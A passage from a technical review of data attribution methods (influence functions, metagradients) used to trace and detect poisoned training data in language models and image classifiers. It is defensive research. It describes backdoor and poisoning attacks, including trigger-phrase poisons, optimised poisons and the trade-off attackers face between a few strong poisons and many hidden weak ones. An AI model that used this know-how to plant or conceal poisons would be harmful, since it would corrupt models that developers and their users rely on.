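Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on every task. In some applications, simpler tools that do no attribution, such as language models used as classifiers, matched or beat the attribution methods. So when the harm is visible in the training text, a defender may not need to calculate influence.

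### When the data don't look like the harm

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing tracing on harmful data that do not resemble their effect. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their four datasets contained strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school math problems with mistakes in the solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the researchers knew which examples were harmful.

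An ordinary influence score depends on the wording of one chosen output. Kowal and colleagues found that this can lead to irrelevant matches. One violent answer also mentioned privacy and speech laws, and the themes that ordinary influence linked to it included legal terms and tax relief. They therefore replaced the output with a direction in the model's activations that stands for a general trait, such as being "evil". If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for the input x, and v is the direction, the new measurement is

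f = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence calculation stays the same, with EK-FAC supplying the curvature.

Two simplifications make the method much faster. The first, which Kowal and colleagues call projection difference, assumes equal curvature in every direction and ignores how the parameters connect the training example's activations to the test input's. It measures roughly how much further the training answer lies along v than the answer the model would have given anyway. The second, called a vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and calculates only v · a for the training example, so it can give a high score to text that the model would have written without further training.

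The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the training data with each method, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a language model judge how evil its answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The faster methods also did well on the opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the trait. But on the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence.

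This supports the idea that influence has an advantage when the cause does not look like the effect. A wrong sum contains nothing evil, so comparing it with an evil direction may reveal little, whereas influence estimates the effect of training on it. But the test was easier than tracing a real attack, because half the data were harmful and nobody had tried to disguise the harmful examples. The vector filter also screened for a general trait, while the search in Li and colleagues' study retrieved examples similar to one output. Neither team tested poisons optimised to look unrelated to the behaviour they cause, so it is unclear how well influence would find them.

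The advantage requires a lot of computing. For 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds, ordinary influence 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds. The last two figures exclude the time to calculate the inverse Hessian.

### Allowing for luck in training

Two training runs on the same examples can produce different influence scores. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and changed only the order of two examples. This greatly changed the influence score of one of them. A defender who relied on a single run might therefore delete an example that would have looked harmless in another run.

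Panda and colleagues define influence as how easily one could tell whether training had included an example, given how much training runs vary anyway. Repeating the training hundreds of times would take too long, so their method, f-INE, collects evidence throughout one run:

1. At many points in training, measure how closely the gradient of a random batch that includes the suspect example matches the gradient of the test input.
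2. Do the same for batches without the suspect example.
3. Subtract the corresponding signal from a second model trained alongside the first, to reduce trends that have nothing to do with the example.
4. Measure how easily a threshold can separate the two sets of results.

If α is the share of one set that falls on the wrong side of the threshold and β is the share of the other set that does, the score is

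μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 16%, for example, μ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The method tries every threshold and keeps the μ furthest from zero.

In the main test, Panda and colleagues added 50 politically biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three training runs than LESS's did.

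The difference can come from poisons whose gradients match the test question only occasionally, but strongly when they do. One such poison was a story about Biden's childhood that ended with a mild criticism. LESS, which averages over training, scored it at 0.04, while f-INE, which takes account of the rare strong matches, scored it at 2.64.

These results are still modest for a defender. LIMA has about 1,000 examples, so a fifth of the data would be about 200 examples, only about 30 of them poisons. The only baselines in the language model test were LESS and random choice. The sample poisons mention Biden by name, so searching the data for his name might have worked just as well.

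Panda and colleagues say that the computation f-INE needs grows with model and dataset size at the same rate as for TracIn and LESS. In practice, they used gradients from 100 checkpoints, and the second model adds more computation.

### Toxic text that nobody planted

When researchers plant the poisons themselves, they know which examples are bad and can calculate a tracing method's precision and recall. Naturally harmful data isn't labeled, and some documents are only partly harmful, so the best test there is to change the data the method flags and retrain the model.

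In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of ordinary web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to a set of toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Documents often scored high because of common words and punctuation. Coalson and colleagues' method, IF-Guide, therefore subtracts each document's influence on harmless outputs from its influence on toxic ones. It also scores individual tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. It then selects up to 2% of all tokens, including some immediate neighbours of the highest-scoring ones, and trains the model to make the selected tokens less likely. This goes further than deleting them, which would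 only stop the model from learning them.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Lower perplexity on ordinary text is better.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Remove text with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
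| Remove text flagged by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD (steering each output with a second model) | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity but harmed ordinary performance the most. The harm was much smaller when Coalson and colleagues used the method to fine-tune an existing model. The comparison with the two filters doesn't show how much the influence estimates helped, because the filters remove text while IF-Guide trains the model against it. Penalising the text that the toxicity classifier flagged would have been a fairer comparison.

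The same classifier was used to choose the toxic reference examples and to score the outputs, so the model might have learned to avoid only what that classifier detects. But toxicity also fell when measured with a second classifier, designed to detect subtler insults and stereotypes. It dropped from 56.3% to 23.0%, compared with 27.8% for RAD.

Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours by using a smaller proxy model and faster arithmetic, and the choice of proxy made little difference to the final toxicity. They did not test planted poisons. An attacker could hide poisons in text that has little in common with the reference examples, and the choice of proxy might then matter more.

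Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on naturally harmful data, using OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, the method that needs the least computation, gave the best overall result, though the evil scores were low even without filtering.

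### Tracing a fault in a released model

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unplanned fault in OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, where neither of them works. The institute publishes the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an ordinary instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It still refused the same request without the addition, so a standard safety test would probably miss the problem.

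The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs of answers. Various language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them to decide which one in each pair the trained model should prefer. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. These faulty pairs resembled poisons, but they came from an automated process rather than an attacker.

Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by the average activations on the preferred answer minus those on the rejected one. They represented the fault in the same way, as the average activations on the new harmful answers minus those on the old refusals. They took all these activations from the model before DPO. A pair's score was the cosine similarity between the two differences. Two pairs about the same harmful request can push the model in opposite directions, one toward compliance and the other toward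 refusal. Subtracting gives their scores opposite signs, whereas an ordinary similarity search might treat the pairs as near matches.

Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by removing 30,000 of the pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the DPO training on the 7-billion-parameter model. This cut the rate of harmful answers by about 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Both results were better than those from LESS or a language model that judged the pairs. They estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs $30 with their method, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model judge.

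They also found the fault without knowing what to look for. They took the changes in the model's answers to random user prompts, compared them with a random sample of the training pairs, and grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. One group linked harmful requests to pairs that rewarded compliance. Others linked short greetings to longer replies, or showed where the model had learned to put titles in bold. A person still had to look through the groups and decide which mattered.

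This is good evidence that tracing can help repair a real model, but the most effective method again compared activations. It also required the data and a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, and most developers keep both private.

### When the training data are unknown

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, use influence estimates for cases where only the developer has the training data. Their method, CodeSIFT, looks for batches of requests that cause a coding model to write insecure code. It scores the model's answers, so it does not identify which training examples taught the model to write them.

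For each generated answer ẑ, CodeSIFT estimates the size of

H⁻¹∇L(ẑ)

which is how far the parameters would move if the answer received a little weight in training. The idea is that insecure answers are less typical of what the model has learned, so accommodating them would take a larger change. The method averages the scores for several answers to each prompt, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the average for the whole batch is higher than for a set of known harmless prompts. Since the real training data are unavailable, it estimates the curvature from 100 samples of public code.

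Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 prompts designed to produce security flaws and 400 harmless ones, and tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. For flaws in logins and access control, the area was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts they tested, and close to 1 when 40% to 50% of the prompts were malicious. For flaws in cloud and network code, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98.

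The three baselines were tools that scan code for known patterns. One of them, Bandit, came close to CodeSIFT on one model but did little better than guessing on the other two. The comparison doesn't show that the influence calculation was necessary, because none of the baselines used the model's gradients or activations. CodeSIFT also can't identify which prompts in a batch are malicious, and it is least reliable when the batch is small.

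## How accurate are influence estimates, and what does more accuracy buy?

The direct way to test an influence estimate is to remove some training data, retrain, and check whether the estimate predicted the change; finding known poisons is an indirect test. The standard methods do poorly on the direct test for neural networks, while a newer approach that differentiates through the training run is nearly perfect on small image classifiers and short fine-tuning runs. The newer approach has also produced a much stronger attack on image classifiers, but as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether it finds poisons better.

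### Predict, retrain, compare

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from the work on datamodels. For a single measurement, such as the loss on one test photograph, the test has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing 1% of it, for example.
2. For each subset, add up the estimated effects of removing its members.
3. Retrain the model without that subset and record how much the measurement changed.
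4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

An LDS of 1 means the estimates rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Researchers usually average the score over many measurements.

Influence estimates can get a perfect LDS even if the changes they predict are the wrong size. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and the influence formula predicts that removing a number x changes the mean by −(x − 4)/5. Adding the predictions for 1 and 2 gives a rise of 1, but removing both raises the mean by 1.67. Adding the predictions for 4 and 10 gives a fall of 1.2, but removing both lowers the mean by 2. The prediction for every pair is 40% too small, but the predictions rank the pairs correctly, so the LDS is 1.

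The random subsets also make the LDS less informative about poisoning. If 500 of 50,000 training examples are poisons, removing a random 1% of the data removes about five of them. A high score shows that the estimates can predict the effect of removing those five along with 495 other examples. A defender wants to know the effect of removing all 500 poisons, which may be much larger.

### Fragile estimates, or a different question?

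Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) raised the first detailed doubts about the accuracy of influence estimates in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with a network small enough for them to calculate the exact Hessian, trained on a classic dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between the influence scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

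Approximating the inverse Hessian wasn't the main problem, since it made these results only slightly worse. Basu and colleagues partly blamed the straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as the loss curves more sharply, as it did in their deeper networks. On ImageNet, they found even the effects measured by retraining noisy, so a low correlation there might reflect noise in the retraining as much as error in the estimates.

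Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions answer a different question accurately. This question describes the local adjustment that Grosse and colleagues later used to test their estimates for language models. Let θ₀ be the model's current parameters and yᵢ(θ) its output on training example i. The adjusted model without example z has the parameters θ that minimise

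(1/n) Σ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θ₀)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which for a squared-error loss is the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which cancels z's contribution to training. The third keeps the parameters close to their current values, and λ is the damping constant. Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of the weight removed from z, the proximal Bregman response function.

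Suppose someone fitting the five numbers stops training early, at θ = 3.5 instead of 4. Deleting the 10 and then training to the end gives 2.5, a fall of 1. But the extra training raises θ, which offsets part of the fall caused by deleting the 10. With λ set to 0, the local question is which θ minimises (θ − 3.5)² − (10 − θ)²/5. The answer is 1.875, a fall of 1.625, which is much closer to the fall of 1.5 that deletion causes in a fully trained model.

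Bae and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the true effect. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | Local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
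| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 training examples per network, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. Influence functions predicted the local adjustment fairly well but did not predict the result of retraining from scratch at all.

Bae and colleagues suggest that the local answer is good enough for finding mislabelled examples and for crafting poisons. The suggestion about poisons is less convincing, because the victim will often train from scratch, and Infusion's edits had less effect as retraining got longer. The local answer may help a defender understand an existing model, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen if they delete the suspect examples and retrain from scratch.

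### Differentiating through the training run

A more direct approach treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made this practical for models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Let w stand for some part of the training setup, such as the weights of the examples or the pixels of a photograph, and let A(w) be the parameters that training produces. The metagradient of a measurement f is

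∇f(A(w)), taken with respect to w.

Unlike the usual influence formula, it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. We can see the difference by starting at θ = 0 and fitting the five numbers by moving θ halfway to their mean at each step. After two steps, θ is 3. How much would θ change if the 10 were larger?

- Raising the 10 by 1 raises the mean by 0.2.
- The second step passes half of this on to θ, which is 0.1.
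- The first step also passes on 0.1, but the second step halves this contribution to 0.05.
- The metagradient is the total, 0.15.

Changing the 10 to 15 should therefore raise θ by 0.75, and it does, from 3 to 3.75. The edit formula predicts a rise of 1 because it assumes training has finished.

For a neural network, the calculation runs backwards from the last training step to the first, and at each step it needs the model's parameters and the optimiser's internal state. Storing the results of every operation would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Storing only the parameters and optimiser state after each step takes less space, but still too much for a large model.

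Engstrom and colleagues solved this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then works backwards from the last segment, dividing each one the same way until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. For a run of 1,000 steps with k = 10, it stores about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, but runs each training step about four times. The repeats must match the original run exactly, so the order of the data and all other random choices have to be fixed.

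Even an exact derivative can be useless if it holds only for extremely small changes. With ordinary training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got metagradients that were infinite or didn't help improve anything. A slight change to the data could change the derivative drastically, so it soon pointed in the wrong direction.

They therefore looked for training routines that respond more smoothly to changes in the data. To measure smoothness, they trained a network on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much in the same direction. They checked whether the parameters kept moving the same way, giving more weight to those that moved furthest. Wider networks responded more smoothly, as did networks with a scaled-down final output or with normalisation before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest routines were slightly less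 accurate than the best ordinary ones.

### A much stronger attack

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. In each round, the attacker trained a model on the current data and computed the metagradient of its loss on separate validation images. They then changed every pixel and label of the 1,000 images slightly in the direction that raised this loss, and moved any value outside its valid range back to the nearest valid one.

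The poisons lowered the deeper network's accuracy on new images from 92.4% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data.

The best previous attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits. This attack, from later work by Lu and colleagues, first chooses bad parameters and then crafts poisons that make training settle there, an idea that also worked on spam filters. Lu and colleagues had reported a larger drop, but they did not require the poisons to be valid images.

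More accurate derivatives probably account for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The two attacks also search in different ways, and only the new one retrained the victim's model and corrected the poisons after every round. Running the same procedure with influence functions in place of metagradients would have been a clearer test.

The attacker also needed the full training set, validation images of the same kind as the test images, and the victim's training procedure. They did not need to know the random choices in the victim's run, since each round used a new starting point and a new data order. The victim didn't have to use a smooth training routine either. When Engstrom and colleagues put the finished poisons into the training data for a standard version of the network, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

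The attacker could change the pixels without limit and could also change the labels, so a person checking the data might have noticed the poisons. The result is therefore evidence about how much damage a well-informed attacker can do, but much weaker evidence about hidden poisons like those in Witches' Brew.

### MAGIC and the single training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied the same method to attribution. It computes the metagradient of one measurement with respect to the weight of each training example, which gives every example a score. The sum of the scores for any set of examples predicts the effect of removing that set.

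When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas the other two methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because a linear prediction gets worse as the dataset differs more from the original.

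Ilyas and Engstrom's test suited MAGIC because it measured how one particular model would have turned out on different data, with the same initial parameters and data order each time it was retrained. Two ordinary training runs on the same data produce different models, and no attribution method can explain that difference from the data. TRAK averages over several models to predict how a new run would behave on average, and EK-FAC estimates a local adjustment, so neither was designed for this task. MAGIC could also predict the average result of a new run, but this would require repeating the calculation for several runs and averaging the scores.

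MAGIC also needs a smooth training routine. If the ordinary routine isn't smooth, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out anything the model learned during those steps, including from poisons.

Each MAGIC measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. For one output of the CIFAR-10 classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC becomes the slower method when there are many outputs to trace, because its computing time grows with each one and the other methods' times barely change.

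### Cheaper scores and longer runs

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing many outputs with less compute. The metagradient of a sum is the sum of the metagradients, so a single pass back through training can measure any weighted combination of outputs. The method measures a few well-chosen combinations and estimates each output's scores from them. Of its two versions, MAGE reproduces the scores themselves more closely, while SPELL is better at predicting the results of retraining.

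The tests of SPELL covered 500 outputs from a CIFAR-10 classifier and 500 from a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories. The table shows the LDS with 1% of the training data removed.

| Method | Passes back through training | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

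With a tenth as many passes, SPELL kept less than two-fifths of MAGIC's score, so most of the accuracy still requires the additional passes. With 5% of the data removed, MAGIC's score fell to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 0.99 on the language model. A defender looking for the common cause of several bad outputs may not need SPELL, because they can add those outputs together and trace the sum in one pass.

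Training a language model from scratch is a harder test. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to models trained on a mixture of web text and simple arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation went back through 30,518 steps. Even at the lower rate, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³. The usual 32-bit number format only goes up to about 10³⁸, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the metagradient's size gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

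MAGIC worked much better on short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues got LDS scores of 0.86 to 0.99 for four stretches of 100 steps, while a plain product of gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when a stretch was extended to 400 steps, though the batch size also changed in that test. Analyzing a short stretch can't reveal poisons the model saw before it, so a defender would have to know roughly where in the run to look, or check many stretches.

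Even accurate scores held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). Patterns for whole categories of training data did carry over. For example, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. Individual examples that an attacker picks using scores from a trial run may therefore have little special influence on the victim's run, even if the victim uses the same data.

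Other recent work tries to explain or avoid these errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies simpler methods that also follow the training run, and identifies the learning rate and the run's length as the two factors that govern the error of the approximation itself. It also proposes a version of influence for AdamW, a common optimiser. This fits with Thrush and colleagues' finding that their metagradient reward worked only when the calculation followed Adam.

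In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes a way to predict what a model would output if any given subset of its training data were left out, with an error ε as small as the user likes. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the stability of training, which Gunn checked only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model. The method uses higher-order derivatives, so it might capture interactions between examples that a sum of separate scores misses. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the computation required grows in proportion to 1/ε², so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much computation.

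Developers of larger models may choose not to estimate influence at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the inverse Hessian as intractable at its scale and instead retrieves training passages similar to the model's output. The paper describes this as a scalable proxy for influence and doesn't claim that the retrieved passages caused the output.

### Would better accuracy find more poisons?

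Ilyas and Engstrom name unlearning and debugging among the possible uses of MAGIC, but they tested only predictions about removing random data. The closest test of how accuracy helps a defender is in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). Ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this with little extra computation, and describe a simple class of poisoning attacks that would fool detectors based on ordinary influence functions but not detectors based on the corrected ones.

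An attacker could exploit such an error by making a poison unusual. In linear regression, suppose a poison supplies 90% of the curvature in the direction it pushes the model. The usual formula leaves this curvature in place when the poison is removed, so it gives only a tenth of the true effect. A defender who ranks examples by these scores might miss the poison.

For backdoors with many similar poisons, however, greater accuracy may not help. Removing one of 500 of them might hardly change the model's answer, so an exact estimate would correctly give it a score near zero. Khaddaj and colleagues had this problem with their datamodels until they used smaller training subsets, which contained fewer poisons. More precise estimates for the larger subsets would not have solved it.

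*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the LDS from retrieval benchmarks, which test whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Finding poisons is closer to retrieval. The paper also links poor attribution in language models to redundant examples and distractors. It improves attribution by scoring individual tokens and combining the highest scores in each document.

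Rough scores can also be good enough for a first search. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* used the fast DataInf approximation, and its shortlists still contained most of the poisons. A more accurate method might shorten these lists, but someone would have to test this on planted poisons. A small test is practical, since MAGIC takes about 15 minutes to trace one bad output of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

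## Does the attacker or the defender gain more from better attribution?

Better attribution probably helps the defender more when someone has already seen the bad output and a few strong poisons caused it. It probably helps the attacker more when they can place only a few examples and don't have the resources to test them by training models. If the attacker can place hundreds of crude poisons, they may not need attribution, and each poison may be too weak for the defender to notice.

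In the experiment with the largest gain so far, an attacker used metagradients to lower an image classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. No matching experiment exists for defenders, so the comparison depends on what each side knows, how much compute it has, and how rare the poisons are.

### What the attacker has, and lacks

Rosser and colleagues argued that an attacker needs only one set of edits that works, while a defender has to guard against every such set. But the edits have to work in the victim's model, and the attacker may not learn whether they did until the model is in use. Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of working and a 20% chance of being noticed. After five independent attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one has worked and a 67% chance that someone has noticed at least one. A defender who confirms even two poisons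 from a failed attempt can use them to look for others.

The attacker can also test poisons by training a proxy model on them. In *Pick Your Poison*, a run took Muhamed and colleagues about three minutes in the smaller tests and about 40 minutes in the larger ones, on a single data-centre graphics processor. But an attacker who can run such tests has less need for influence estimates. The results on SmolLM-360M show how the best method depended on the number of runs:

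| Method | Training runs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 | 36% |
| TRAK | 1,500 | 54% |
| Random sets, keeping the best | several hundred | about 45% |
| SAILS | about 370 | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for successful attacks | about 6,500 | 74% |

Random search beat the ten-run TRAK result in fewer than 100 runs, so influence estimates were most useful to an attacker who could do very few runs. Someone attacking pretraining data is likely to be in that position, because pretraining even a small proxy model takes a lot of computing. But the estimates have also been least accurate for long training runs.

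The attacker also has an advantage because it can score a small pool of candidates, whereas a defender may have to score the whole training set. Muhamed and colleagues' main tests used 800 or 900 candidates.

The attacker usually lacks the victim's model, the rest of its training data, and control over later training. The sets that SAILS chose for one model had only a modest advantage on others. Influence rankings may transfer better, at least for broad behaviours. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used a ranking from OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to choose which examples to rewrite for three larger models. The chosen examples generally had much more effect than random ones. OLMo2-1B and its 7-billion-parameter relative shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

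This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that changing only the random seed almost completely reshuffled a ranking. However, the rewriting study averaged behaviour over 300 questions, which may pick out useful kinds of example and not just the quirks of one run. Lee and colleagues also found that patterns for whole categories of data carried over. An attacker without the real model may therefore be able to find the right kind of document to poison, even if they can't find the best individual one.

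### What the defender has, and lacks

The strongest general argument for the defender is that they move second. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that the attacker has to choose the poisons first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. They justify publishing their results on this basis, since a warning should help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic, which took part in the study, thinks defenders have the advantage in data poisoning for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

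Moving second helps the defender only if the defender inspects the training data and knows what to look for. The attacker may also know the usual defences and prepare for them, as Koh and colleagues did when they crafted poisons to pass five filters. Souly and colleagues argue about defence in general and did not test whether attribution could find their poisons.

A defender who trained the model can use the real parameters and data instead of a proxy. They may also have the saved checkpoints that methods such as GAS need, and perhaps a record detailed enough to repeat the training exactly, as MAGIC requires. An outside investigator may not have the parameters, the data, the checkpoints or the training record.

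The defender can measure the bad output, but only after it occurs. With a backdoor, the attacker decides when to use the trigger, so the first bad output may also be the first successful use of the attack.

The defender also doesn't know how many attacks the dataset contains. Even if the known bad output disappears after retraining, a second attack with a different trigger may still be in the data.

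### Strong poisons are easier to find

If both sides measure influence the same way, a poisoned example that helps the attacker more also gets a higher influence score. The attacker must therefore choose between a few strong examples that stand out and many weak ones that don't. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose *k* poisons have to shift the measurement by a total of F. On average, each poison has a score of F/k. Suppose also that the scores of *n* clean examples follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The largest clean score will then be close to

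σ√(2 ln n)

which is about 5.26σ for a million examples. (The true maximum is usually a little lower, nearer 4.9σ.) An average poison stands out if F/k is larger than this.

If F is 50σ, up to nine poisons stand out on average, because 50/5.26 is 9.5. With 250 poisons, each would average only 0.2σ and would not stand out from the clean examples. An estimator that halved σ would raise the limit from nine to 19. To make all 250 stand out, an estimator would have to reduce σ by a factor of about 26.

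More accurate attribution helps the defender most against an attacker who can place only a few poisoned examples. That attacker also has the most reason to use influence estimates, because each example needs to have a large effect. An attacker who can place 250 poisoned examples can hide them by making each one weak.

A defender can improve the odds of finding the poisons by clustering the examples and summing the scores in each cluster. Suppose they sort the million examples into 4,000 clusters of 250, and all the poisons fall into one cluster. If the errors are independent, the sum of 250 clean scores has a standard deviation of √250 × σ, or 15.8σ. The poisoned cluster's total of 50σ is then 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The highest clean cluster would reach about 4.1, so the poisoned cluster would not stand out. But if σ were halved and the poisons' scores stayed the same, the poisoned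 cluster would be 6.3 standard deviations above zero, well above the rest.

Better accuracy therefore helps a search for groups more than a search for individual poisons. Halving σ roughly doubles the number of poisons that stand out individually, but it roughly quadruples the number that stand out as a group. In practice the gain may be smaller, because similar documents probably have similar errors, which would not cancel when added. The poisons may also fall into several clusters. Muhamed and colleagues used greedy search to choose poisons for their refusal backdoor, and the best set they found covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Sorting by topic would have separated those poisons, but they shared a trigger and a response, which a defender could use to group them.

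The calculation also assumes that the poisons' effects add up, which may not be true if many poisons create the same backdoor. If their separate scores summed to only half of F, four poisons would stand out instead of nine, and a more accurate estimator wouldn't increase that sum.

The defender also has to know the right measurement. With the wrong one, F may be close to zero however accurate the scores are.

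Better estimation can't remove all of σ, either, because clean examples differ in their true influence. If half the variance in their scores comes from these real differences, a perfect estimator would lower σ by only 29%, and the limit would rise from nine poisons to 13. Halving the error instead of removing it would raise the limit to 12.

Real scores probably also have more extreme values than a bell curve, and a poison would have to score above those to rank at the top. But poisons vary in strength, so even if the average one doesn't stand out, the strongest few may, and removing those can be enough to stop an attack.

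### How many poisons does an attack need?

Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

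Souly and colleagues used crude poisons and did not use influence or any other method to choose or improve them. Each poison began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by at least 50.

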